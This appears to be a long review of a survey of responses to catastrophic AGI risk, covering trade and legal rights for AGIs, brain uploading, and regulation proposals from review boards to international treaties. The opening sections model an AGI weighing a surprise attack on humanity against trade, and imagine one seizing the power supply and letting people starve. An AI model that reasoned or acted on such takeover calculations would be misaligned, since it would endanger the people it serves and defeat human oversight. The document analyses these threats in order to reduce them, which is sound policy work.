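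Small contracts are different because a court can enforce them. For example, an AGI might design a vaccine in return for computing power. In the model, each such deal is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 deals, each side's total passes 5,000, and trading becomes more valuable than a successful surprise attack.

This result depends heavily on patience. The model ignores discounting, and Salib and Goldstein write that including it would generally just mean that more deals were needed. That is wrong if the discount is constant. If each deal is worth a fraction *d* of the one before, then even an endless series is worth only

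3 / (1 − *d*),

which exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is above 0.9994. Doubt about the future has the same effect as impatience. If an AGI saw a 0.1% chance after each deal that people would end the arrangement, it would expect trade to be worth 3,000 in total, and attacking would look better. Larger deals would fix this, and so would more frequent ones if they reduced the discount between deals. Salib and Goldstein do expect many billions of agreements. The proposal therefore depends on how much trade is worth over a given period, compared with what an attack could seize.

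Even when trade is worth more, mutual attack remains stable, because a side that trades while the other attacks gets nothing. If peaceful trade is worth 6,000 in total, trading is the better choice only for a side that thinks the other is more likely than not to keep the peace. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this problem and argue that granting AGIs legal rights would help by showing them that people intend to cooperate.

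They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence between humans. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But the traders in both cases were humans, who have similar needs and cannot copy themselves, so this is weak evidence about how a trading partner would behave if it might soon no longer need the other side.

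Salib and Goldstein take a more hopeful view of human work than the survey does. They imagine an AGI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. If computer chips limit how fast it can do this, it may hire people to maintain its servers, because people don't use chips to stay alive. If energy is the limit, people compete with it for the resource it values most, and it would do better to take the world's power supply and let them starve. People are therefore worth keeping as partners only if they are good at something and use little of whatever the AGI is short of.

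One partial answer to the objection that AGIs would replace people is that war destroys resources the two sides could otherwise divide. Salib and Goldstein consider a war that destroys 20% of all resources and that either side is equally likely to win. Each side can expect 40% from fighting, so both would prefer a peaceful division that gave each of them more. The same reasoning applies when the sides are unequal. If AGIs had a 95% chance of winning, they would expect 76% from war and people would expect 4%, so a peaceful division could leave people with anything between 4% and 24%. Peace might survive a large gap in power, but people would have to accept a small share, as Hanson expected. They would also need some assurance that AGIs would not demand a larger share as the gap widened.

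Salib and Goldstein would deny AGIs the right to improve themselves, to copy themselves freely or to have full privacy, partly to slow that widening. Somebody would have to enforce these limits against AGIs that wanted to evade them, which is the same enforcement problem described in the survey. They accept that no legal arrangement could make an all-powerful AGI cooperate, because it would gain nothing from trade and risk nothing by attacking. Their proposal can therefore work only if takeoff is slow enough for courts and trade to matter. But it does not require AGIs to share human values, so it could be useful if research on safe AGI falls short.

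## Enhancing humans

Laws and trade protect people only while AGIs need them or have reason to fear them. Another response is to enhance people so that they keep pace with AGIs. Sotala and Yampolskiy write that if people could improve themselves as much as AGIs improve, gains in AGI capability would in principle not be a problem.

Some proposals would enhance people but leave them biological. Philippe Verdoux, a writer on existential risk, suggested that *cognitive enhancement*, or improving people's ability to think, could let them solve problems that nobody now understands. This might help them deal with existential risks. It would also make dangerous technologies easier to build, as the survey points out, so an enhancement available to everyone would help careless AGI developers as much as safety researchers. The survey therefore suggests combining it with *moral enhancement*, which Persson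 and Savulescu favoured, to encourage cooperation. But moral enhancement would have to reach most of the people capable of building AGI, including those who saw nothing wrong with their motives.

Others wanted to join brains to machines. Kurzweil expected people to begin with brain–computer interfaces, move on to tiny robots inside the brain, and end with full uploading. The engineer Kevin Warwick thought people could enhance themselves by becoming cyborgs, and the computer scientist Peter Turney proposed linking an AGI to a human brain so that the two became one entity. De Garis objected that a computer could have so much more processing power than a brain that the biological part of the hybrid would hardly matter. Kurzweil agreed that direct connections would keep people level with AGIs for only a couple of extra decades.

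Sotala and Yampolskiy reply that much depends on the design. An artificial extension built on the same architecture as the brain, and integrated with it gradually, might leave a person roughly human, with their original values, while a connection to very different software might not. This is a fair answer to the worry about values, but it doesn't help the biological part keep up.

Moravec proposed uploading, which would abandon the biological brain entirely. The neuroscientist Randal Koene criticised plans for safe AGI and considered uploading more feasible and more reliable. Moravec was less hopeful, because he expected uploading to arrive after AGI and thought uploads would be weaker than AGIs unless they became radically non-human.

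### Why the survey prefers uploading

Sotala and Yampolskiy consider uploading the most promising kind of enhancement because software avoids many of the limits of a physical brain. Researchers could record all the relevant activity in an uploaded brain at any level of detail, and change any part of it instantly, without slow and possibly dangerous surgery. An upload could also move to faster hardware, whereas a partly biological mind's remaining neurons would slow it down.

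Uploading might also help with the design of AGI. An AGI could work out a person's goals directly from the uploaded brain, while the upload pointed out its mistakes. Designers would then not have to write human values down.

Philosophers disagree about whether an upload would be conscious, or would be the same person as the original. The survey sets both questions aside, because uploads that protected humanity from AGIs would be useful whatever the answers. This is reasonable for judging whether uploading reduces risk, though someone volunteering to be uploaded would care a great deal about both questions.

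### A faster research team

The survey's most concrete use for uploads is a research team that runs much faster than everyone else. The team would have more time to work on the other approaches to AGI risk. If it finished before anyone else could run a similar team, it might also avoid having to trade safety for speed.

If ten safety researchers have a two-year lead and run at five times human speed, each gets ten years of working time, so the team does 100 researcher-years of work instead of 20. But some research has to wait for outside processes, such as a computer training the system under study. If 20% of the work cannot go any faster, the survey's formula for partly automated research gives an overall speed-up of about 2.8, so each researcher does about five and a half years of work in the two years. Running the researchers at 100 times human speed would raise the overall speed-up only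 to 4.8. A very fast team is therefore most useful for work that is almost all thinking.

The fivefold speed is an estimate from *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 LessWrong memo that relied on an AI model for many of its calculations. The estimate assumes that a computer must update every simulated neuron once per 0.1 milliseconds of brain time. At five times human speed, each update can take at most 20 microseconds. On 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, roughly the number needed to hold one brain in memory, the calculation alone takes about 11 microseconds, which leaves about 9 for communication between the chips. At ten times human speed, each update can take only 10 microseconds, which is too short. Better hardware could raise this limit, but experiments were still far below it. In 2024, a simulation of 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 chips ran at about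 1/120 of real time.

By the memo's estimate, one upload costs about $40,000 an hour, so ten would cost $7 billion over two years. If an upload runs at five times human speed, each hour's worth of human thinking costs $8,000, which is 40 times the memo's figure of $200 for a senior knowledge worker. The same money would hire a far larger team of ordinary humans, so uploads make sense only if the work depends on a few particular people, or on a long sequence of ideas that more people couldn't work through any faster.

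### Would uploads come first?

None of this helps if AGI arrives before uploading. An upload might need a very precise copy of a brain's low-level details and a lot of computing power, whereas AGI developers can choose designs that run efficiently on the computers they have. Yudkowsky drew an analogy with flight, in which it is much easier to work out the principles of aerodynamics and build a Boeing 747 than to enlarge a living bird until it can carry passengers while keeping it alive and healthy.

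Sotala and Yampolskiy offer an analogy that supports the opposite view. Someone who knows no architecture but wants a sturdy house may do better to copy an existing one than to design a new one.

The house analogy works only if the builder can see which features keep the house standing, and neuroscientists don't yet know which features of a brain a copy must include. The 747 analogy is also weak, because it suggests that engineers must understand intelligence before they can build it. Developers of large language models trained networks on human writing without copying a brain or first understanding how intelligence works. This third route has moved much faster than brain emulation.

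### Brain emulation in 2025 and 2026

A *connectome* is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections, or synapses, between them. To make one, researchers preserve a dead brain, cut it into extremely thin slices, photograph the slices under an electron microscope and trace each neuron from slice to slice. Software does most of the tracing, and people correct its mistakes.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews progress in this work. The first complete map of an adult fruit fly's brain appeared in October 2024 (Popular Science, *Scientists mapped every neuron of an adult animal's brain*). The zebrafish larva figures below come from *A connectomic resource for neural cataloguing and circuit dissection* (Petkova, Herrera and colleagues, 2025). Zanichelli and colleagues give about 120,000 neurons for the mouse sample, while Scientific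 American's *Biggest Brain Map Ever Shows Mouse Neurons in Stunning Detail* gives about 82,000.

| Brain or sample | Neurons | Progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | About ten complete maps |
| Adult female fruit fly | 139,255 | Complete, with about 50 million synapses |
| Zebrafish larva | More than 180,000 cell bodies | 30 million synapses; correction of whole-brain maps continues |
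| Mouse, 1 mm³ of cortex | 82,000 to 120,000 | More than 500 million synapses; about 0.2% of the brain |
| Human, 1 mm³ of cortex | About 16,000 | 104 neurons fully checked; less than a millionth of the brain |

Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a complete map of a male fly's brain, but described modelling the human brain as still out of reach. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, over 600,000 times as many as the fly's.

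A map of a brain's connections also falls short of an upload. In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly, and released a video of a virtual fly that walks, cleans its head, turns towards a smell and eats. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, explains how much such a model has to add to the map. Its example is a 2024 fly model by Philip Shiu and colleagues at Berkeley. The map showed which neurons were connected and by how many contacts. The researchers used machine-learning predictions for the type of each synapse, and gave every neuron the same firing threshold because nobody can measure the threshold of each cell.

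When Shiu and colleagues switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the motor neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts. Real flies extend their mouthparts when they find something sweet. The team then tested the model's predictions by using light to activate neurons in living flies. Some predictions held and others failed. The results show that wiring alone can explain a surprising amount of simple behaviour, but the model is far from a copy of a particular animal's mind.

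Zanichelli and colleagues call a model an emulation only if it reproduces the internal causes of behaviour as well as the behaviour itself. By contrast, they say, a language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer's style well but would probably make up an answer if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary. Checking for internal causes requires recordings of living brains, and nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once in enough detail to tell them apart. The best recordings cover about 80% of a zebrafish larva's brain and half of a roundworm's nervous system.

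Computing power is a smaller obstacle to brain emulation than the lack of good experimental data, which the report summary *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) names as the main barrier. Researchers used the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku to run a model of the mouse cortex with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It's Wildly Realistic*.

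For a team of emulated researchers, the most serious gap in present models is learning. Most models keep the strength of each synapse fixed, so an emulation of this kind could not form new memories or do research. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* suggests that it might behave plausibly for only seconds or minutes. The rules by which synapses change over hours and days are hard to discover, because the methods that show individual synapses destroy the tissue and so capture only one moment. Slightly wrong rules might produce a person who thinks and feels as if under the long-term influence of a drug.

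Maximilian Schons, who led the 2025 report, writes in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* that he took up brain emulation mainly to reduce the risks of advanced AI, but is now less sure it would help, given how fast AI is developing. He expects a human emulation within the next few decades. His optimistic date is the late 2040s, which depends on somebody first emulating a brain of under a million neurons, and he says it could take 20 to 50 years longer. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* quotes this estimate and predicts AGI within 20 years, probably within five to ten.

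Both dates are guesses, but there seems to be more reason to doubt that uploading would come first than there was in 2013, when several writers cited in the survey expected uploading and AGI at around the same time. AGI might speed up the work on uploading. The memo's estimate is 3 to 12 months for learning how neurons change, 2 to 4 for tests on mice and 2 to 4 for scanning a person, or 7 to 20 months in total if the steps are done in sequence. The uploads would then arrive after the AGI they were supposed to prepare for.

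### Staying ahead, and staying human

Even if uploads came first, they might not stay ahead for long. Many advantages of being software depend on the mind being easy to modify, and human brains did not evolve to be. An upload could test changes on copies of itself and restore the original if they failed, but it might still find few changes that made it much more intelligent. "Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk" argues that an AGI must be easy to modify for engineers to manage it as a software project, so later AGIs could overtake uploads. It makes an exception for AGIs created by other means, such as artificial life. Trained networks are also a partial exception, since developers cannot simply read and rewrite what the networks have learned, though retraining them is still far easier than altering a brain.

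Competition could also change what uploads value. Hanson argued that employers would want copies of good workers, and that some uploads would agree to be copied. Most of the population would then come to descend from uploads who didn't mind copying, or deletion as long as another copy survived. This can happen quickly without anybody changing their mind. Suppose 1% of uploads agree to be copied and their number doubles every year, while the rest stay constant. After *t* years, the willing make up a share of

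0.01 × 2^*t* / (0.01 × 2^*t* + 0.99),

which is 56% after seven years and 91% after ten.

The researcher Carl Shulman thought competition would favour copies willing to sacrifice themselves for the others, which might lead to a world of vast numbers of short-lived minds. Bostrom's fear of a civilisation without humour or love applies to uploads too. He also speculated that people might hand over so many skills to unconscious software modules that they stopped experiencing anything, yet still outcompete those who refused. Theft could have similar effects, since anyone who seized an upload's hardware could replace the upload with a copy of a mind loyal to them.

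Sotala and Yampolskiy worry about the loss of nearly everything valuable, but they don't assume that all change in values would be bad, because values have always differed between generations. This problem is distant because uploads need so much computing power. The memo's figures suggest that all the AI chips in the world at the end of 2027 could run about 5,000 uploads. A few companies or governments own the hardware, so a population that small would grow only as fast as they allowed.

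Those owners are a more immediate concern, as is the fast team itself. The survey warns that such a group might wield tremendous power and would have to be extremely trustworthy. A longer lead would bring more danger as well as more benefit, because the team could use the extra time for safety research or for anything else. Shulman had suggested ways to make uploads more trustworthy, but an honest person might not stay honest after being uploaded and running several times faster than everyone they knew.

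### A way to buy time

According to the survey, uploading "might still turn out to be a useful tool for handling AGI risk". It might give other approaches more time, and uploads might help control unsafe AGIs until somebody could build safe ones, but AGIs would probably outperform uploads at everything eventually. The introduction lists "merging with machines" among the promising medium-term options, but the conclusion is more cautious.

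The guarded version is better. Enhancement doesn't make any AGI safe, so it cannot by itself pass the survey's test. The survey also raised the concern that uploading research might produce AGI by accident. According to the memo's estimate, spending $100 million on brain emulation would bring AGI forward by about a day, so this concern now seems minor.

The benefit of uploading has shrunk more. AGI is likely to come first, so uploads could give people more time only if they stopped developing more powerful AI while building the uploads. The memo's most favourable case for emulation assumes a worldwide moratorium. Uploading would then depend on the kind of restraint it might have made less necessary.

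## Regulating research

Unlike enhancement, regulation would limit what AGI developers build, or at least influence what they build first. Many early calls for regulation gave little detail. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard wanted international rules to ensure that AGIs would value people's long-term well-being. The sociologist James Hughes thought that state agencies and global cooperation could deal with AGI as they had dealt with earlier technologies. Only a few writers explained who would make the decisions and what they could forbid.

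### Review boards

In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* (2014), Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox, a research associate of the Singularity Institute, proposed review boards for AI research, modelled on those that have overseen medical and social research at universities since the 1970s. A team of AI experts trained in the ethics of advanced AI would examine each research proposal and decide whether it was narrow AI or might lead to AGI. Narrow work, such as mail sorting or spellchecking, could go ahead. Work that might lead to AGI would face restrictions ranging from supervision to funding limits to a partial or complete ban. The boards would encourage safety research unless its risks were out of proportion to its benefits.

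Yampolskiy and Fox wanted review boards mainly because of the danger to humanity, but also because an AGI modelled on people might feel pain, which would make some experiments on it unethical. Medical review boards protect research subjects, so they fit the second reason better. Biosafety committees, which also protect people outside the laboratory, are a closer match for the danger to humanity. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (2019) recommended modelling AI review committees on biosafety committees, with some features of the committees that review research on humans and animals.

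Yampolskiy and Fox cited the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists drew up rules for combining DNA from different species, as evidence that scientists would cooperate. The rules set standards for containment and prohibited some experiments, such as cloning pathogens. Scientists have largely kept to them, although breaking them could have given a laboratory a competitive advantage. University review boards have also regulated experiments despite having little formal power to enforce their decisions.

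But a biologist usually knows whether an experiment involves a pathogen, while an AI researcher may have no idea what a new method will lead to. In 2017 Ashish Vaswani and colleagues, most of them at Google, introduced a network design called the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* and tested it mainly on translation. A board would probably have classed the project as narrow AI, yet the transformer became the basis of large language models. Boards would therefore have to review projects before work began and again as the systems grew. They would also need legal power over private companies, which university boards do not have.

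### Posner's federal board

Posner's proposal would have been legally binding from the start. Scientists in dangerous fields would have to submit their projects to a federal board for assessing catastrophic risks, which would forbid any that put human survival at undue risk. In *How to reduce the catastrophic risks*, a chapter of his 2004 book *Catastrophe*, Posner insists that society cannot leave such measures to scientists.

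In *The Big One*, a review of Posner's book, Parson (2007) explains that Posner set superintelligent machines aside because they would require decades of scientific progress. Posner's main example of a dangerous experiment was a particle accelerator. Some people feared that colliding heavy nuclei might produce a "strangelet", a particle that would convert the matter around it until the whole Earth had become a dense sphere about 100 metres across. Most experts considered this almost impossible.

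A hostile reviewer for Mises Daily described Posner's plan as a federal agency that would weigh the costs and benefits of each project. The accelerator case shows how difficult that would be. As Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York prepared to start a new collider in 2000, researchers there and at the European laboratory CERN estimated upper limits on the risk, based partly on the Moon's survival through billions of years of cosmic rays. Parson gives their results; the last column assumes a world population of six billion.

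| Estimate | Upper limit on the risk per year | Expected deaths per year at that limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CERN | 1 in 500 million | 12 |
| Brookhaven, main estimate | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
| Brookhaven, higher alternative | 1 in 50,000 | 120,000 |
| Brookhaven, lower alternative | 1 in 500 billion | 0.012 |

A board that accepted the lowest figure would have had little reason to stop the collider, while one that accepted the highest would have found it very hard to approve. The same laboratory produced both figures under different assumptions, and they differ by a factor of ten million. A board assessing AGI would have even less evidence to work with, because people have never observed AGI arising in nature.

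Parson concludes that Posner developed his method in little detail, and that applying it consistently would raise fundamental problems he did not address. Livermore (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk Review*, puts more of the blame on institutions. American agencies routinely weigh costs and benefits when they regulate car safety and air quality, but they have largely not done so for catastrophic risks, mainly for procedural reasons. Better procedures would probably get more risks examined. But for a new technology, the result would still depend heavily on the assumptions, so it would matter a great deal whether developers had to prove their project safe or the board had to prove it dangerous.

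The United States has since adopted a much weaker measure than Posner proposed. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the federal emergency agency to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years, according to a report by Van Abel, Yonekura and colleagues (2024) for the research organisation RAND. Posner wanted a body that would also judge individual projects and stop the worst ones.

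### Wilson's treaty

A federal board could do nothing about research abroad. Grant Wilson proposed an international treaty in *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law* (2013), and Sotala and Yampolskiy considered his proposal possibly the most detailed plan for regulating AGI. Wilson worked at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a think tank. According to GCRI, the *Virginia Environmental Law Journal* accepted the paper. Many of the paper's legal models come from environmental law.

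The treaty would cover bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI, and states could add other technologies later. Wilson thought only bioengineering posed an immediate catastrophic risk, but he wanted one treaty for all three because he expected them to merge. He wanted the treaty to be worldwide because research can move abroad. For example, when the United States was considering a ban on human cloning, the physicist Richard Seed threatened to do his cloning in Mexico or Japan.

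The treaty's central idea is the *precautionary principle*, which allows or requires action against a serious hazard before scientists are certain of it. Weak versions, such as the one in the 1992 UN climate convention, only say that lack of full scientific certainty should not be a reason for postponing measures, without obliging anyone to adopt a particular measure. The convention on trade in endangered species is stronger because it requires states that are uncertain to act in the best interest of conserving the species. Wilson wanted a binding duty of this stronger kind.

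The duty would begin when an international body of experts found "reasonable grounds for concern" that a risk exceeded the acceptable level. Sotala and Yampolskiy give the phrase as "reasonable level of concern", but Wilson's wording, taken from a European Commission document, puts more emphasis on evidence. States would then have to regulate the technology, or even ban it until researchers knew more about the risks. The treaty could also require the technology's supporters to rebut the experts' concern before they continued. Wilson's example is a swarm of tiny robots that search for oil underground.

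For some technologies, no amount of research would reveal how likely a catastrophe was. In those cases, the experts could work out how to prevent the worst outcome, however unlikely it seemed, and states would have to take those steps if they had a modest cost and did not take money from other crucial investments. Wilson suggests requiring an approved failsafe in any superintelligent AI that controls weapons. Alternatively, states could restrict the technology until evidence showed that the damage would fall short of a global catastrophe.

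The body would include scientists, lawyers, officials and representatives of civil society, from a fair range of countries. It could issue permits, set rules for laboratory safety, ban particular technologies and punish violations. States could overrule its decisions by a majority or two-thirds vote. The experts could also draft changes to the treaty, including adding new technologies. These changes would bind every member if enough members voted for them.

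Wilson modelled this last power on the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Under the protocol, a two-thirds vote can tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers, even for states that voted against the change. But adding new chemicals has required amendments, which bind only the states that ratify them. Wilson's plan would therefore take more control away from governments than the protocol did, and many of them would value the technologies it covers far more than refrigerants.

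Wilson also proposed new courts for cases about catastrophic risks. He argued that ordinary courts handle these cases badly because American judges consider whether expert evidence is testable and generally accepted, and nobody can safely test a catastrophe. Opponents of the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator, had asked courts in several countries to stop it, and all of them failed. In the United States, an appeals court ruled that one plaintiff had no standing. Wilson suggested either national "science courts", which would have to consider minority scientific opinions, or an international court open to citizens. For some activities, the technology's supporters would have to prove that the risk was acceptable.

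Most of the remaining measures concern everyday supervision:

- Laboratories doing sufficiently dangerous work would register, give notice of certain activities and open their records to international inspectors.
- Scientists would receive safety training and follow a code of conduct, enforced by bodies like the bar associations that discipline American lawyers. They would have to report colleagues who broke the rules.
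- States would limit the number of dangerous laboratories to what regulators could effectively oversee.
- Reviewers could require scientists to remove sensitive details from publications, but not to withhold their findings altogether.

The treaty could use an existing organisation, such as the United Nations or the World Health Organization. In an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Wilson and his colleague Seth Baum wrote that a new body might be best, partly because AI seemed to fall outside the mandate of the UN's environment programme.

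The treaty's greatest difficulty is that a prohibition would be easier to start than to end. A panel would need only reasonable grounds for concern about AGI to start one. To rebut that concern, developers would have to show that a machine nobody has built would be safe, and they might need to build something close to it to do so. A temporary prohibition could therefore last indefinitely, which would be close to relinquishing the technology. The alternative rule about modest costs avoids this problem but would exclude effective but expensive measures.

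### Steering research without restricting it

John McGinnis, an American law professor, thought that governments should fund projects to create safe AGI and not try to regulate AGI development at all. Funding requires no agreement between countries and no decision about which research to forbid. It also avoids the risk of mistakenly banning valuable work, since a mistaken grant would usually just waste money. But funding does not restrain anyone, and the survey's test covers other developers' AGIs too. To pass it, the funded projects would have to produce either an AGI that could restrain the others or safety methods so cheap and useful that other developers adopted them voluntarily.

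Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, suggested funding research into safe AGI the way venture capitalists fund start-ups. An organisation would back several promising teams and stop funding any that failed to make significant progress. This would avoid years of spending on hopeless projects. However, funders would find it harder to tell whether a team had come closer to making AGI safe than whether its system had learned a new task. Without a good measure of safety, the money would tend to go to the teams with the most capable systems.

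Goertzel and his co-author Joel Pitt favoured open-source development instead of regulation. Hibbard also wanted open-source AGI, but did not see it as a substitute for regulation. When anyone can read and change a program's code, more people can find its faults, and a single company has less chance to hide a dangerous design. But anyone can also remove the program's safety features. Open source also conflicts with Wilson's proposal, because his reviewers could remove the technical details that open-source developers would want to share.

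### Choosing what to speed up

Regulation and funding could both serve the broader strategy of *differential technological progress*, which Bostrom defined in 2002 as trying to slow the implementation of dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, "especially those that ameliorate the hazards posed by other technologies". Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon later defined *differential intellectual progress* as "prioritizing risk-reducing intellectual progress over risk-increasing intellectual progress". Their version also includes philosophy and basic science. For AI, it means advancing safety research faster than capabilities research, so that developers can build safe superhuman AI before anyone can build the unsafe kind.

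Suppose that at the present pace safety research needs another 30 years, and AGI will arrive in 20. If policy multiplies the speed of safety research by *s* and the speed of AGI development by *c*, safety research finishes first when

30/*s* < 20/*c*, or *s*/*c* > 1.5.

Whether safety research finishes before AGI arrives depends on their relative speeds. If AGI is 20 years away and safety research needs 30, the research could finish first if it went twice as fast, taking 15 years, or if AGI development went half as fast, taking 40. A review board that slows AGI development and a grant that speeds up safety research can therefore serve the same strategy.

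Sotala and Yampolskiy object that nobody knows which kinds of progress to speed up and which to slow down. Better communication networks, for example, could make AGI more dangerous by connecting more machines to the internet, where it could reach them. But the world might become so networked anyway that AGI would be a major threat even without further improvements. In that case, improvements could help by making networks more resistant to attack.

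The same uncertainty applies to AGI itself. Yudkowsky argued that developing it is dangerous until researchers have solved the philosophical problems of safe design and know which designs are safe to pursue. Goertzel and Pitt wanted to invest in AGI early, while tools and hardware were still primitive enough to keep progress slow and gradual. If they were right, delay could be harmful, because hardware would keep improving and make the eventual jump larger.

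Safety research can also speed up AGI development. In the example above, doubling the speed of safety research is not enough if it also makes AGI development more than a third faster. With a 40% increase, AGI would arrive in 20/1.4 ≈ 14.3 years, before the safety work was finished. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues, including Legg, trained AI systems using people's judgements of which behaviour was better, hoping to help systems pursue goals that people find hard to write down. OpenAI later used the approach to make ChatGPT more helpful, and so more attractive to customers.

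This objection counts most against steering broad technologies such as networks and computer hardware, which have many effects, both good and bad. It is weaker for narrower work, such as testing whether a particular design conceals its goals, though a funder would still need to ask how much the results would help developers build more powerful systems.

### A verdict without a method

Sotala and Yampolskiy write that they are "generally supportive of regulation, though the most effective regulatory approach remains unclear". They acknowledge great difficulties, but support it because international regulation of many technologies has succeeded and because an AGI arms race seems to be one of the worst possible scenarios.

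The first reason shows that international regulation can work, but not that AGI is like the technologies it has worked for. The parties to the Montreal Protocol could list the chemicals they wanted to control, and manufacturers could develop substitutes, but AGI research has neither advantage. The second reason supports regulation only if regulation makes a race less likely, and limits that applied only to some countries might encourage others to go faster.

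The verdict is sensible as a general preference, but it gives a government little guidance. It leaves open whether to use boards or a treaty, and whether public funding should replace restrictions, as McGinnis wanted. Wilson's less dramatic measures, such as registration and inspection, seem the best place to start. They would be useful under almost any approach, because regulators cannot restrict dangerous research they don't know about.

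### Two predictions and the laws of 2026

Sotala and Yampolskiy thought AGI regulation was unlikely in the near future, because mainstream academics did not consider AGI a serious threat. They expected more rules for AI applications with a major effect on society, but thought these rules would probably not extend to basic AGI research.

The first prediction held for about a decade. The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its rules for developers of general-purpose models began to apply a year later. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires companies that have annual revenue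 above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents. It defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, which is far broader than the survey's definition. Neither law uses AGI as a legal category.

The second prediction was partly right. The AI Act exempts systems and models developed solely for scientific research, most research and testing before a product reaches the market, and purely military uses. But the laws affect some work before release. European developers must notify the Commission once they know a model will cross the computing threshold, and California's largest developers must send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Europe also began regulating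 general-purpose models before most high-risk applications, though the survey might lead one to expect the reverse. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the EU had postponed its duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Neither the European nor the Californian law requires developers to get a board's permission before training a more powerful model.

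## Why the survey doubted that restraint would hold

Sotala and Yampolskiy supported regulation even though they listed many reasons it might fail. Shulman wrote in *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009) that writers who expected machines to transform the world rapidly had already answered calls for regulation by predicting that competition between jurisdictions would defeat it. Some pointed to failed efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

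### Drawing a line around AGI

A government that wants to restrict AGI has to define what it is restricting. Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, believed that narrow AI and AGI were different in kind, but said they would find it hard to devise a rigorous test to distinguish them. They asked how intelligent a call-centre chatbot or a house-cleaning robot would have to be before a government banned it. A workshop of about a dozen AGI experts had tried to write tests for progress towards AGI and reached no definitive conclusions.

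Enforcement would also be difficult. A regulator might have to stop a hedge-fund programmer from replacing an approved statistical method with a better machine-learning one. Goertzel and Pitt thought it absurd to imagine the United States forcing search engines back to AltaVista's 1997 standard because newer ones processed language in ways that might lead to AGI.

This is a strong argument against a law that simply bans "AGI". But laws often deal with vague concepts by measuring something else. No clear line separates sober drivers from drunk ones, so governments limit the alcohol in a driver's blood. The EU and California use the amount of computing in a similar way. Such a threshold will catch some harmless projects and miss some dangerous ones, especially as developers learn to do more with less computing. Similarly, Lamberth and Scharre (2023) called a total ban on military AI unworkable,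 but thought states could prohibit some uses if they defined them clearly and could verify one another's compliance.

### The advantage of being first

Sotala and Yampolskiy warned that a single country's refusal to cooperate might lead to catastrophe, and noted that global cooperation on nuclear disarmament and climate change had been very difficult. If ten countries could build AGI and each had an independent 95% chance of keeping an agreement, the chance that all ten kept it would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If only two countries could build AGI, it would be about 90%. An agreement is therefore much more likely to hold while few countries can build AGI.

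Limits on AGI development might even encourage rivals to go faster, since the first country to build AGI could gain an immense economic and military advantage. The survey attributes this argument to the British writer Maxwell Cade, de Garis, McGinnis and Miller. Goertzel and Pitt added that a widely violated ban could be worse than none. Such a ban would slow AGI development somewhat, but move the work to "rogue nations", whose developers might care less about ethics.

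Shulman and Armstrong (2011) explained why a lead in AGI might matter more than a lead in other weapons. A country with slightly worse drones can still defend itself with older weapons, including nuclear ones. But an intelligence explosion would speed up the development of all later weapons. If it made research 20 times faster, a six-month lead would be worth ten years of ordinary progress, which might be enough to disarm a nuclear-armed rival safely. Leads of more than six months have occurred before. The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, even though the Soviet Union had spies in the American project and Britain had taken part in it.

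The argument relies heavily on an intelligence explosion. Without one, a six-month lead would stay at about six months, and a country would have much less reason to risk everything for it.

Shulman and Armstrong also expected the most optimistic or reckless countries to take the lead, because they would give up more safety for speed. History offers little guidance on how leaders would weigh a decisive advantage against a serious risk of destroying everyone. Before the first nuclear test, Manhattan Project scientists considered whether it might ignite the atmosphere, but their informal calculations suggested that this was extremely improbable, so leaders never had to decide whether to accept a serious risk.

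Miller thought the race could cause a catastrophe before anyone built AGI. If a country believed its rival was close to building AGI, it might launch a nuclear first strike, even if it expected to lose most of its own population in the retaliation.

### Miller's treaty problem

Every country would have an interest in avoiding such a war, but Miller thought most might violate an AGI treaty anyway, because they could easily do so in secret. In the illustrative payoffs below, each country either keeps the treaty or cheats by secretly trying to build AGI.

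| | Country B keeps the treaty | Country B cheats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Country A keeps the treaty | 60 each | A 0, B 80 |
| Country A cheats | A 80, B 0 | 20 each |

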